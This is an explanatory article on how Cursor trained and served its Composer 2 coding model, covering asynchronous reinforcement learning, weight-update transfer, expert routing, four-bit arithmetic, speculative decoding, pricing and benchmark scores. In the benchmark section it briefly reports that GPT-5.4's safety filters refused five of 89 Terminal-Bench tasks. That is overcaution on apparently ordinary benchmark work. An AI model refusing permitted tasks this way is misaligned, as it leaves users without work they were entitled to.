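Cursor kept training stable mainly by generating rollouts with recent weights. It sent out new weights after every training step, and the inference engine (the software that generates the model's text) could switch to them partway through a rollout. In the hour-long example, the first action comes from weights six versions old, but the last comes from nearly current ones, so the average lag falls to about three versions.

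Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *PipelineRL*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems with 128 GPUs, using 48 for generating and 80 for training. The model reached the same reward in about half the time it would take on a schedule that alternated between generating and training, with 32 updates per batch, the most that schedule allowed without training diverging. They estimated the alternating schedule's speed from smaller measurements, so the factor of two is approximate.

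When the weights change mid-rollout, the KV cache still holds keys and values computed with the old weights, and the model keeps using them. Piché and colleagues found that keeping the old cache, rather than recomputing it, moved the model's behaviour only slightly further from that of the current weights. But their test used sequences of 2,048 tokens, and a Composer rollout can be a hundred times longer.

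*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) confirms the advantage over alternating schedules. In its experiments, this kind of pipeline raised the level at which performance plateaued and reached it faster, while few other design choices did both. A maximum lag of eight steps worked as well as a maximum of four.

More hardware cannot remove all of the lag, because an agent running a ten-minute test suite has to wait ten minutes however many GPUs are available. Piché and colleagues list such delays among the limits of their method.

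### One training cluster, several for rollouts

The trainer's GPUs exchange data constantly and need a very fast network, so they have to be in one place. Rollouts are independent, so small groups of GPUs can generate them anywhere. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, the run used GPUs in three regions and CPUs in four, with the CPUs running the coding environments. Cassano said on the podcast that there were four clusters, while Fireworks AI's *Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think* quotes him as saying "3 (sometimes 4)". The number probably varied during the run.

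Cursor spread the work across clusters because large ones are hard to find. Dzhulgakov said that a cluster twice the size would have been much harder to get. Cursor could also borrow the GPUs that served Composer 1.5 at hours when few customers were using it.

Fireworks AI supplied the inference engine and ran it in all of these places. Cassano said Cursor could have built its own engine but preferred to have its engineers work on training. An efficient engine also reduces the share of GPUs needed for generation. Processing a token in training takes roughly three times the arithmetic of generating it, because the trainer computes a forward pass and two sets of gradients. Ideally, one generating GPU can therefore keep three training GPUs busy. Dzhulgakov described the conventional split as two generating GPUs for every training GPU, which Cassano attributed to poorly optimised open-source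 engines.

### Sending only the weights that changed

A full copy of the model is about a terabyte. Sending it to another continent at one gigabyte per second would take 17 minutes, longer than a training step, so Cursor sent only the changes since the previous upload. Each training process kept a copy of its previous upload, compared it with the new weights, and put the compressed changes in shared online storage. Each inference cluster downloaded the changes and rebuilt the exact weights, without a direct connection to the trainer.

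Sources give different sizes for these updates. The times below assume the same transfer rate of one gigabyte per second and take "a handful of gigabytes" to mean five.

| Account | Size of an update | Transfer time |
|---|---|---|
| Full copy, for comparison | 1 terabyte | 17 minutes |
| Sequoia Capital's podcast: about 20 times smaller | 50 GB | 50 seconds |
| Fireworks AI: average in a sample setup | 22 GB | 22 seconds |
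| *Composer 2 Technical Report*: "a handful of gigabytes" | 5 GB | 5 seconds |

The podcast figure was rough, but it agrees with the typical range of 3 to 5 per cent of the full weights given in another post, Fireworks AI's *Why Building Mega Clusters Is Wrong*. The technical report describes the Composer 2 run itself, so its figure is probably the best guide. The number format may explain part of the difference between the figures, since fewer weights change when each has fewer digits. Any of the three sizes is small enough to send at every step.

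Fireworks AI also sends a full copy of the weights from time to time, so that a cluster does not have to rebuild them from a long chain of changes. Most of the download and unpacking happens while the engine is still generating. Dzhulgakov said the transfer usually takes under a minute and the engine pauses for perhaps 30 seconds to swap the weights.

The updates are small even though Cursor trained every weight. Hugging Face's *Shipping a Trillion Parameters With a Hub Bucket* (2026) explains why for weights in bf16, a common 16-bit format. Neighbouring bf16 numbers are so far apart that a change Δ*w* to a weight *w* disappears in rounding if

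$$|\Delta w| < \frac{|w|}{256}$$

A typical weight is about 0.019, so a change has to exceed 0.00007 to appear in the 16-bit version. At a common learning rate for reinforcement learning, one step moves a weight by about 0.000003, which is about 25 times too small. The trainer keeps a more precise copy of the weights, where these small changes add up until they are large enough to change the 16-bit version.

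Outside groups have confirmed this on smaller models. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) found that over 98 per cent of bf16 weights were identical between versions eight steps apart. In *RL over Commodity Networks*, Ruan and colleagues (2026) made updates 79 times smaller for an 8-billion-parameter model and trained models across up to four regions. Throughput was within 9 per cent of what an ideal single data centre would achieve. Hugging Face has published an open version of the method. In its test on the word game Wordle, generation paused for about a second per update.

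### When two engines give different probabilities

The trainer has to recompute the probability of every token in a rollout because the update depends on those probabilities. Its results differ slightly from the inference engine's, even when both use the same weights and the same text.

The cause is rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 1,004 each time and rounds it to 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. The trainer and the engine add up millions of numbers in different orders, and the order can even change with the number of requests the engine is handling.

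A user would rarely notice the difference, but it matters in reinforcement learning because the signal is weak and the calculation assumes that the rollouts came from the policy being updated. For example, subtracting the group's mean reward leaves the average gradient unchanged only if that assumption holds. Software can force training and inference to add numbers in the same order, but Dzhulgakov estimated that this would make the system two or three times slower. Cursor and Fireworks AI instead removed what he called 90 per cent of the difference, which slowed the system by a few per cent.

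Mixture-of-experts models are especially sensitive because choosing experts is all or nothing. Suppose that, as the agent writes the word `discount` in `cart.py`, seven of the eight experts are clear choices and two are almost tied for the last place:

| | Expert 7 | Expert 9 | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference engine | 0.5001 | 0.5000 | Expert 7 |
| Trainer | 0.5000 | 0.5001 | Expert 9 |

A difference in the fourth decimal place has sent the token through a different part of the network. The trainer then computes a different probability for `discount` and adjusts expert 9, which wasn't used to generate the word.

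Such near-ties are common because every token passes through dozens of routers. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. About 10 per cent of its routers chose different experts in training than in generation, and 94 per cent of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer.

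### Replaying the router's choices

Their remedy, which Cursor adopted, is router replay. The inference engine records which experts it used for every token in every layer, and the trainer uses the same ones. The trainer still computes its own scores *s*_i and uses them to weight the experts' outputs. If *S* is the recorded set, expert *i* in that set gets the weight

$$g_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{s_j}}$$

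This version is for Qwen's router. The router can still learn, because the weights depend on its current scores. In the example, the trainer now uses expert 7 with a score of 0.5000, which almost exactly matches the engine. For Kimi K2.5, the record holds 480 expert numbers per token, which take up just under a kilobyte at two bytes each.

In Ma and colleagues' test, replay halved the divergence between the two engines, bringing it close to that of a model without experts. They also trained the Qwen model on software tasks, where training collapsed after about 90 steps without replay but stayed stable with it. Replay raised the best score on SWE-bench Verified from 31.8 to 38.6 per cent. It made each step about 3 per cent slower.

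Cursor added a plausibility filter that replaces a recorded expert with one of the trainer's own candidates if the trainer's router scores the recorded expert far below its top choices. In the near-tie, the filter would keep expert 7 because its score of 0.5000 is almost at the cutoff. If newer weights had lowered that score to 0.1, the filter would replace it with expert 9. Cursor reports that the filter reduced the mismatch at the 99th percentile, among the worst-matched tokens, but doesn't give the threshold or the size of the reduction.

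Replay also conflicts with changing the weights mid-rollout. If the engine switches to new weights and recomputes its cache, the early tokens have two sets of routes, the ones that produced them and the ones that later tokens relied on. The trainer cannot replay both in one pass. Ma and colleagues describe several solutions, and the simplest is to keep the old cache. Cursor used both replay and mid-rollout weight changes but has not explained how it combined them.

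### Is replay the right correction?

Other groups agree that routing matters but disagree about how much replay helps. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) says replay greatly improved stability and allowed learning rates that had previously been too high. In *Relax* (2026), replay reduced the mismatch by about 38 per cent, but runs with and without it earned the same reward throughout. Replay may not help runs that are already stable.

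The main objection comes from Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Router Drift Control*. If the current router would choose expert 9 and the trainer forces expert 7, expert 9 gets no gradient from that token. They call this a bias. Their alternative leaves the routers alone and discards the 8 per cent of responses whose routes differ most between generation and training. They combined it with truncated importance sampling (TIS), which multiplies each token's gradient by the ratio of the trainer's probability to the engine's, up to a cap. These are the best scores each method reached on two maths competitions, with a 30-billion-parameter model and asynchronous training:

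| Correction | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4% | 50.7% |
| TIS | 65.0% | 54.8% |
| Router replay | 68.7% | 53.1% |
| Discarding responses, with TIS | 71.2% | 59.6% |

Replay prevented a collapse, but accuracy declined late in training. Ma and colleagues had found that replay was clearly better than TIS and that combining the two gave no further gain. The results probably differ because their comparison used fresh rollouts, with one update per batch. The recorded route is as good as the trainer's own when the weights are the same and only rounding differs. But once the weights have changed, the router may have learned a better route, and replay holds it to the old one. *PR2* (2026) also identifies outdated routes as a weakness of replay and tries to predict the new ones instead.

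Composer 2's training was highly asynchronous, so the objection applies to it. Cursor's filter partly addresses the objection by letting the current router choose the experts if its scores have clearly changed. None of these studies tested replay with such a filter.

### Calculating with four-bit numbers

Cursor also used very short number formats to save time. Cassano said the company has tens of thousands of GPUs while the big labs have millions, and has to get the most out of each one. The model's experts used a variant of NVFP4, NVIDIA's four-bit format, in the forward pass, which computes the model's probabilities. They used the eight-bit MXFP8 format in the backward pass, which computes the gradients.

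Cursor mixed formats because only the forward pass has to match the inference engine, which runs in four bits for speed. The backward pass happens only in the trainer, so Cursor could use more precision there.

Apart from its sign, a four-bit number in NVFP4 can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6. Scales stretch this short list to fit the data. As *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) explains, the standard format has an eight-bit scale *s* for each block of 16 values and a precise 32-bit scale *g* for the whole tensor, the table of numbers for all the tokens in the calculation. The stored version of a value is

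$$\hat{x} = g \cdot s \cdot c, \qquad g = \frac{M}{6 \times 448}$$

where *c* is the four-bit number and *M* is the largest value in the tensor. The constants 6 and 448 are the largest numbers that the four-bit and eight-bit formats can hold.

The trouble is that *M* may come from any token. Suppose the largest value in an early token's block is 1. If *M* is 4, the ideal block scale is 448/4 = 112, which the eight-bit format can hold exactly, and the 1 is still 1 after rounding. If a later token raises *M* to 5, the ideal scale is 89.6. The nearest available number is 88, and the early token's value becomes

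$$\hat{x} = \frac{5}{6 \times 448} \times 88 \times 6 \approx 0.98$$

A later token has changed an earlier one, which cannot happen during generation because the later token does not exist yet. The trainer's probabilities therefore depend on future tokens, which biases its gradients. Other rollouts in the same batch can also change *M*. Cursor found that reinforcement learning diverged with this format, so it gave each token its own *g*. This slows the calculation slightly but makes a token's scale depend only on that token.

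Training stability also depended on how the GPUs did division. GPUs offer an exact version, which follows the standard rounding rules, and a faster approximate one. When Cursor used the fast version for NVFP4, training diverged after about a hundred steps. Cursor doesn't explain why, but the wide gaps between four-bit numbers may be the reason. A result just below 5 rounds to 4 and one just above it rounds to 6, so an error in the last digit can change the rounded value from 4 to 6. Eight-bit numbers are much closer together, and Cursor has used fast division for MXFP8 since the first Composer without trouble.

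*miniTE* (2026), from InfiX.ai and NVIDIA, independently tested much of this on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. With the standard format, the results for the tracked tokens changed in five of six cases when the researchers swapped the other tokens in the batch. With one scale per token, the results were identical to the last bit. After about 1,000 training steps, average scores over five benchmarks were 54.57 per cent with one scale per tensor, 56.35 with one per token and 58.84 with 16-bit numbers.

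This result supports Cursor's choice, although the standard format only made the model learn less well here and did not make training diverge. These runs used TIS, which may have prevented divergence. *miniTE* also found that neither a finer scale nor matching the expert choices was enough to make the two engines agree, because other details of the calculation still differed. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) matched the reward of 16-bit training while using NVFP4 in the trainer and formats with more bits for the rollouts. Four-bit training can work well, but the gap of about 2.5 points in *miniTE* suggests that it may reduce quality somewhat. Cursor has not published a 16-bit comparison for Composer 2.

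### Splitting a long rollout between GPUs

A rollout of 200,000 tokens is too long for one GPU to train on, so Cursor split each sequence across eight GPUs, a method called context parallelism. Splitting it into equal lengths would give some GPUs much more work than others, because attention requires far more computation at the end of a sequence than at the beginning.

Take four GPUs and cut the sequence into eight equal chunks, numbered 0 to 7. Chunk *i* attends to *i* full chunks before it and, on average, half of itself, so its work is *i* + ½. Cursor gives each GPU chunk *i* and chunk 7 − *i*, which together always come to

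$$\left(i + \tfrac{1}{2}\right) + \left(7 - i + \tfrac{1}{2}\right) = 8$$

| GPU | Neighbouring chunks | Work | Paired chunks | Work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 1 | 2 | 0 and 7 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | 6 | 1 and 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 and 5 | 10 | 2 and 5 | 8 |
| 4 | 6 and 7 | 14 | 3 and 4 | 8 |

With neighbouring chunks, three GPUs would wait for the fourth to finish 14 units of work. Pairing cuts the longest workload to 8 units, so this part of the calculation takes 43 per cent less time. The GPUs still need each other's keys and values, but they exchange only the compressed lists that Kimi K2.5's attention uses and expand them locally.

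Rollouts also differ in length. One 80,000-token rollout takes about eight times as much attention computation as eight 10,000-token rollouts, although the total number of tokens is the same. Cursor therefore distributed rollouts before each step so that every group of GPUs had a similar amount of computation.

Cursor also split the experts across GPUs, so with expert parallelism over eight GPUs, each holds 48 of a layer's 384 experts. Each token is sent to the GPUs that hold the experts it needs. Cursor sent the tokens in 8-bit form to save time and returned the results in 16-bit form. For Composer 2.5, Cursor arranged the experts separately from the other weights, so splitting each sequence across two GPUs and the experts across eight takes 8 GPUs instead of 16.

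### Recovering from failures

Hardware fails often at this scale, so Cursor ran training, environments, inference and evaluation as four separate services to keep a failure in one from stopping the others. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, the training job survived many partial or complete outages of the inference and environment services. Within the trainer, Cursor used health checks to find faulty machines and kept spares to replace them. Engineers could also update the code of individual processes without restarting the run.

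If the whole job failed, Cursor could restore both the weights and a rollout's environment, using one of Anyrun's memory snapshots for the environment, and then score the rollout's work. Restoring only the weights would have meant repeating long rollouts, which takes a lot of compute.

Cursor also stored finished groups of rollouts, with their advantages and the version of the weights that produced them. After a restart, the scheduler used the version to decide whether to train on a stored group or generate a new one, since a group that has waited too long is off-policy.

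## What is Composer 2 Fast?

Composer 2 Fast is Composer 2 served at a higher speed and price. In its launch post, Cursor describes it as a "faster variant with the same intelligence" and makes it the default. Cursor trained the model in a way that allows quick generation, but hasn't explained how it serves the Fast variant differently.

### What it cost

At launch, the standard variant cost $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens. Fast cost three times as much, $1.50 and $7.50. Suppose the agent in the online shop reads 1 million tokens and writes 50,000 while it fixes a bug:

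$$\text{standard: } 1 \times 0.50 + 0.05 \times 2.50 \approx \$0.63, \qquad \text{Fast: } 1 \times 1.50 + 0.05 \times 7.50 \approx \$1.88$$

A real session with these totals would usually cost much less, because most of an agent's input is repeated. The harness resends the whole history for every action. If the server still has the keys and values for the repeated part, it can skip most of the work of processing it, so Cursor charges less for those cached tokens. According to VentureBeat, the launch prices per million cached tokens were $0.20 for the standard variant and $0.35 for Fast.

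Suppose the agent takes 25 actions. The first request contains 4,000 tokens, and each action adds 3,000 more, of which the model writes 2,000 and the tools return 1,000. The 25 requests add up to 1 million input tokens and 50,000 output tokens, as before, but only 76,000 of the input tokens are new. The last two columns show what this session would cost if Cursor charged the full price for all input, and if it charged the cached price for the repeated input.

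| Model | Input | Cached input | Output | Session, no caching | Session, with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 1.5 | $3.50 | $0.35 | $17.50 | $4.38 | $1.46 |
| Composer 2 | $0.50 | $0.20 | $2.50 | $0.63 | $0.35 |
| Composer 2 Fast | $1.50 | $0.35 | $7.50 | $1.88 | $0.81 |
| Composer 2.5 Fast | $3.00 | $0.50 | $15.00 | $3.75 | $1.44 |

With caching, Fast costs about 2.3 times as much as standard, rather than 3 times. VentureBeat calculates from the list prices that Fast was 57 per cent cheaper than Composer 1.5, but in this session it is only about 45 per cent cheaper, because cached input costs the same on both.

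With Composer 2.5, Cursor doubled the price of Fast and left the standard price unchanged. This session costs almost as much with Composer 2.5 Fast as it did with Composer 1.5. The cached prices for Composer 2.5 come from Cursor's November 2026 *Models & Pricing* list.

The launch post leads with the price of the standard variant, but the default was Composer 2 Fast, which cost three times as much. Teams and enterprises paid the listed price directly, while individual subscribers drew on an allowance for Composer.

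Some developers also got Fast without knowing it. In *Where did Composer 2 non-fast go?*, the forum user dmschlot asked why the separate standard option had disappeared. A Cursor employee replied that the editor now listed one model with a Fast switch, on by default. For a time, Cursor removed the standard variant from its command-line tool altogether. The tool still accepted requests for `composer-2` but sent them to Fast, and its opening message named the model as "Composer 2". An employee admitted in *Cursor CLI unable to use composer 2 classic* that this name was misleading. Helper agents that the main agent started on its own also ran on Fast, whichever variant the developer had picked, according to a reply in *Cursor CLI calling composer2-fast despite always calling with composer2*.

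### How much faster was it?

*With Composer 2, Cursor targets longer coding tasks with lower pricing* (Sawers, 2026) describes a chart in the launch post as showing that Fast generated more tokens per second than competing models, at a lower price per output token. The text of the post gives no number for how much faster Fast was than the standard version.

The speeds come from a single snapshot of Cursor's traffic on 18 March 2026. Cursor adjusted them because Anthropic's tokens are about 15 per cent smaller than those of Composer and OpenAI's GPT models. A Claude model that generates 100 tokens per second therefore writes about as much text as Composer does at 85. Cursor also scaled the output prices of the non-Anthropic models to Anthropic's token size, which reduces Fast's price from $7.50 to about $6.38 per million tokens.

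The adjustment is fair, but the snapshot is weak evidence. Cursor took it the day before releasing Composer 2, when presumably only staff and early testers were using the model. The other models were under their normal load, and busy servers are usually slower. Cursor warns that speeds vary with each provider's capacity.

Tokens per second also overstates the time a developer saves, since a test suite takes just as long to run however quickly the model writes. The testing company Artificial Analysis timed whole tasks with the next model, in Artificial Analysis' *Cursor’s Composer 2.5* (2026). Composer 2.5 took 9.3 minutes per task on average, and its Fast variant took 6.7. If generating text takes up a share *f* of the standard variant's time, and Fast generates *s* times as quickly, then

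$$\frac{6.7}{9.3} = 1 - f + \frac{f}{s}$$

If Fast generated text twice as quickly, *f* would be about 0.56, and tools and other delays would take up the remaining 4 minutes or so. If it generated text four times as quickly, *f* would be 0.37.

In the same test, the Fast variant cost $0.44 per task and the standard variant $0.07, so a developer paid 37 cents more to save 2.6 minutes. At $60 an hour, 2.6 minutes of a developer's time costs $2.60, so the Fast variant is a good deal for someone who is waiting for the answer. The extra speed is worth very little for an agent that works overnight.

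### Drafting several tokens at once

A language model normally generates one token per pass through the network. In each pass, the chips have to read the model's weights from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. Processing several tokens in the same pass would take little extra time, but the model can't start on the next token until it has generated the current one.

Speculative decoding gets around this. A small, fast predictor drafts the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass. Composer 2's predictor is the set of extra layers that Cursor trained during continued pretraining, which the *Composer 2 Technical Report* calls multi-token prediction (MTP) layers.

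Cursor started these layers from random weights and trained them on the same data as the rest of continued pretraining. The layers learned to match the main model's whole probability distribution at each position, a method called self-distillation. Cursor says this made them learn faster. The distribution shows how likely the main model considers every possible token, rather than only which token came next in the text. Cursor first trained the layers on top of a checkpoint from the middle of continued pretraining, then trained them together with the rest of the model during the long-context and fine-tuning phases.

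Suppose the model has written `return price -` and the MTP layers draft three more tokens. The main model processes all three in one pass and calculates its own probabilities for each position. Let *q*(*t*) be the probability that the MTP layers gave to a token *t*, and *p*(*t*) the probability from the main model. The software goes through the draft from left to right and keeps each token with probability

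$$\min\left(1, \frac{p(t)}{q(t)}\right)$$

At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft, because those tokens were predicted from the rejected one. It replaces the rejected token with one sampled with probability proportional to max(0, *p* − *q*). If it keeps all three tokens, the same pass also provides a fourth, because the main model has already calculated the probabilities for the token after the third.

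This procedure produces each token exactly as often as the main model would on its own. A token *t* can appear because the MTP layers drafted it and the software kept it, which happens with probability *q*(*t*) × min(1, *p*(*t*)/*q*(*t*)) = min(*p*(*t*), *q*(*t*)). It can also appear as a replacement. The chance of a rejection is

$$1 - \sum_t \min(p(t), q(t)) = \sum_t \max(0, p(t) - q(t))$$

This is also the number that the replacement probabilities have to be divided by to make them add up to 1, so the two cancel. The total probability of *t* is therefore

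$$\min(p(t), q(t)) + \max(0, p(t) - q(t)) = p(t)$$

For example, suppose the MTP layers give `discount` a probability of 0.7 and `tax` 0.3, while the main model gives each 0.5. The software keeps a drafted `discount` five times in seven, so `discount` appears with probability 0.7 × 5/7 = 0.5. It always keeps a drafted `tax` and replaces each rejected `discount` with `tax`, so `tax` appears with probability 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5.

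A poor draft therefore slows generation but doesn't make the answer worse. This matters for Composer 2 because Cursor describes training the MTP layers in phases before reinforcement learning, which then changed the main model. If Cursor didn't update the layers afterwards, the software would reject more of their drafts, but the output would still follow the main model's distribution. The proof assumes that the software checks drafts by this rule and that the main model computes the same probabilities for several tokens at once as for one at a time. Rounding makes the second assumption only approximately true.

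In the example, the software keeps 0.5 + 0.3 = 80 per cent of the drafted tokens. This acceptance rate *a* is the overlap between the two distributions, which is why it makes sense to train the MTP layers to match the main model. If *a* is the same at every position and the layers draft *k* tokens, the expected number of tokens from each check is

$$1 + a + a^2 + \cdots + a^k = \frac{1 - a^{k+1}}{1 - a}$$

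| Acceptance rate | 1 drafted token | 3 drafted tokens | 7 drafted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.60 | 2.18 | 2.46 |
| 0.8 | 1.80 | 2.95 | 4.16 |
| 0.9 | 1.90 | 3.44 | 5.70 |

With an acceptance rate of 0.8 and three drafted tokens, each check yields about 2.95 tokens on average. Longer drafts help much less when the acceptance rate is low, because the software usually rejects an early token and discards every token after it. Cursor hasn't published Composer 2's acceptance rate or draft length. Code should suit the method fairly well, since an agent often repeats variable names or copies lines from a file it has just read.

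The gain in speed is smaller than the yield, partly because drafting takes time and partly because Composer 2 is a mixture-of-experts model. Each token uses 8 of the 384 selectable experts in a layer. If each token's experts were random, four tokens would use about 31, so a server with one session would read almost four times as many expert weights to check a draft of three tokens. A server with 64 sessions would already read about 284 experts to generate one token for each session, and checking the drafts would raise that to about 382, an increase of only a third. If reading the experts took up all the time, generation with 64 sessions would be about 2.2 times as fast, before counting drafting time.

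### What might separate Fast from standard

Cursor has not said whether both variants use speculative decoding, so the MTP layers may be unrelated to the difference between them. The length penalty from reinforcement learning does not explain the difference, because it shortens the work in both. Cursor comes closest to an explanation on its model page, which recommends Fast for interactive sessions and describes standard as "further optimized for cost per token".

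That description would fit a difference in batch size, which is the number of sessions a server handles in each pass. In a hypothetical example, a pass takes 10 milliseconds with 16 sessions and 30 milliseconds with 128. Each session gets 100 tokens per second in the small batch and about 33 in the large one, while the server's total output rises from 1,600 tokens per second to about 4,300. The small batch is three times as fast for the developer but costs about 2.7 times as much per token.

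Cursor could also speed up the same weights by running Fast on newer chips, spreading each copy of the model over more chips, giving its requests priority, or using longer drafts. Moonshot did offer a faster version of an earlier Kimi model, Kimi K2, in August 2025, and described it as the same model at 40 tokens per second instead of 10 (Willison, 2025).

The prices are little help in deciding which explanation is right, because a company can charge whatever developers will pay for speed. For example, Cursor lists a fast mode for GPT-5.4 that is 15 per cent faster at twice the price. Composer 2.5 has the same network design as Composer 2, so the doubled price of its Fast variant probably reflects a business decision more than a higher cost per token, unless Cursor also made it much faster.

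The claim of "the same intelligence" is plausible. In the forum thread *Only Composer 2 Fast available*, a Cursor employee called Composer 2 "a single model with a toggle called Fast", which suggests that both variants use the same weights. Cursor published no separate scores for the two. Maple, who works for the software company Tessl, tested both variants of Composer 2.5 with 11 skills, which are sets of instructions for particular kinds of work. Three other models scored the results, giving Fast an average of 92.7 per cent and the other variant 92.1. Two runs of the same model might differ that much by chance, though the test would probably miss a small loss of quality.

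### Is it still available?

Cursor appears to have withdrawn both variants of Composer 2. It removed the model's documentation on 8 July 2026, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), a log of changes to the company's pages. The documentation's old address now leads to Cursor's *Composer 2.5* page, and the price list from November includes only that version of Composer.

Composer 2.5 still comes in both speeds, and Fast is the default according to its model page. On the $8 Plus plan, however, Cursor turns Fast off and subscribers can't turn it on.

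## How good was Composer 2, and how far can the scores be trusted?

On tasks of ordinary length, Composer 2 was close to the best coding models of March 2026 and cost far less to use. In later outside tests, it was much weaker on long and difficult tasks. Cursor's published scores could not show this weakness because none of them separates long tasks from short ones.

### Three benchmarks

Anyone can run SWE-bench Multilingual and Terminal-Bench 2.0. SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 real bugs from open-source projects in nine programming languages. The agent receives a bug report and has to change the code so that tests it cannot see will pass. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 command-line tasks, such as building Doom for a simulated processor or working out chess moves, and a program checks the result.

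Only Cursor can run CursorBench, because the tasks come from private code. A tool called Cursor Blame links the code that Cursor's engineers commit to the agent request that led to it. According to *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026), a commentary on Cursor's description of the benchmark, Cursor collects and cleans these pairs and uses the engineer's finished change as the reference answer. An agent grades the attempts and can accept solutions that differ from the reference. Cursor refreshes the tasks every two or three months.

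The tasks are larger than those in public benchmarks, and their prompts are shorter. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives a median of 181 changed lines per task, compared with 7 to 10 for SWE-bench Verified and Multilingual. The median prompt has 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in public benchmarks.

In one CursorBench task, an engineer complains that a scoring job ended with the error "failed after 3 attempts" even though the second and third attempts succeeded. The prompt points to the retry loop and a folder of server logs. The loop looks correct, and the logs contain unrelated warnings that can mislead the agent. To find the cause, the agent has to look beyond the code in the prompt to the code generated by esbuild, a tool that translates newer JavaScript into an older form. The generated code stores the error from a failed attempt and doesn't clear it before the next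 one, so the job still ends with the old error after a later attempt succeeds.

### The case against public benchmarks

Cursor built CursorBench because it found that scores on public benchmarks correlate only loosely with how useful a model is in real work. One reason is that public benchmark prompts give too much detail. For the online shop, such a prompt might include the expected total and the steps that reproduce the error, whereas the developer wrote only "total is wrong when I use a discount code". In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, Nate Schmidt, who runs evaluations at Cursor, describes a CursorBench task whose prompt is an error trace followed by just the word "fix". In another task, the prompt names the wrong module as the cause, to test whether the model will question the user.

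Public tasks also leak into training data. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified after finding that frontier models could write the official fixes from memory. Scores on the benchmark have also become close. Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 scored 73.3 per cent and OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 scored 74.9, a gap that Cursor considers misleadingly small.

Cursor stands to benefit from this argument, but a competitor agrees with part of it. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* also criticises existing benchmarks for giving too much guidance, and Cognition's own task descriptions are a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro.

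CursorBench has some of the same faults, though. In its other published example, the agent must find exactly how many of 954 chat responses contain a bug that repeats the text in growing pieces. The reference solution counts a response only if it contains a chain of at least three pieces, the first of which is 2 to 50 characters long. A competent engineer could choose different criteria and get a different count, so the task may penalise a reasonable alternative, which is what Cursor objects to in public benchmarks.

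### The scores at launch

Where the table has two figures, the first is from Cursor's comparison and the second is the developer's own.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 / – | 66.5 / 75.1 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Opus 4.6 (high effort) | 58.2 | 75.8 / 77.8 | 58.0 / 65.4 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
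| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 / 73.0 | 47.3 / 50.8 |

Composer 2 beat its predecessor on all three benchmarks. Its CursorBench score rose from 44.2 to 61.3, a 39 per cent improvement, though Cursor describes it as 37 per cent.

The comparison with Opus 4.6, Anthropic's leading model at the time, depends on which Opus score is used. On Terminal-Bench, Composer 2 scored 3.7 points higher than Opus did on the official leaderboard with Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, but 3.7 points lower than the Opus score Anthropic reported. The launch post used the higher of the leaderboard score and Cursor's own measurement for every competing model, which was fair to competitors.

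GPT-5.4 scored higher than Composer 2 on all three benchmarks. GPT-5.4 has two Terminal-Bench scores, 66.5 and 75.1. The lower score is partly an artefact, because OpenAI's safety filters refused five of the 89 tasks and Cursor counted them as failures. Those five tasks are worth 5.6 points, so the refusals could explain up to two-thirds of the gap between the two scores.

Differences of three or four points mean little on a test with only 89 tasks, where a score of around 60 has a standard error of up to 5 points. Repeated runs remove only part of that error. Cursor doesn't give the number of tasks in CursorBench. The scores support Cursor's description of Composer 2 as competitive with the strongest models, but not a ranking of it against Opus 4.6.

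### How much did Cursor's training add to Kimi?

The gain over Kimi K2.5 varies greatly between benchmarks, and on SWE-bench Multilingual it almost disappears if one uses Moonshot's own score.

| Composer 2 compared with Kimi K2.5 | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in points, both in Cursor's harness | 25.3 | 8.6 | 14.4 |
| Share of Kimi's failures removed | 40% | 25% | 27% |
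| Gain in points over Moonshot's own score | – | 0.7 | 10.9 |

The 8.6 points on SWE-bench Multilingual split into two parts:

$$73.7 - 65.1 = (73.7 - 73.0) + (73.0 - 65.1) = 0.7 + 7.9$$

Kimi scored 7.9 points lower in Cursor's harness than in Moonshot's tests. Composer 2 scored 0.7 points above Moonshot's result for Kimi. Most of the measured gain on this benchmark could therefore come from learning to work in Cursor's harness rather than from getting better at fixing bugs.

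The prompt may have contributed to Composer 2's improvement over Kimi. Cursor added only "please solve this github issue" to the bug report and gave no instructions about writing or running tests. Reinforcement learning could have taught Composer 2 to test its work without being told, while a general-purpose model may need to be asked. If so, a prompt that asked for tests would have given Kimi some of the same improvement without more training.

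Cursor's harness affects some models' scores more than others. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.6 scored only 2.0 points below Anthropic's own figure, while Zhipu's GLM-5 scored 6.4 points below Zhipu's. On Terminal-Bench, Cursor's score for GLM-5 was 3.4 points higher than Zhipu's. Harness effects can be far larger. *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability* cites a test by the Princeton researcher Sayash Kapoor in which a change of harness raised Opus 4.5's score from 42 to 78 per cent.

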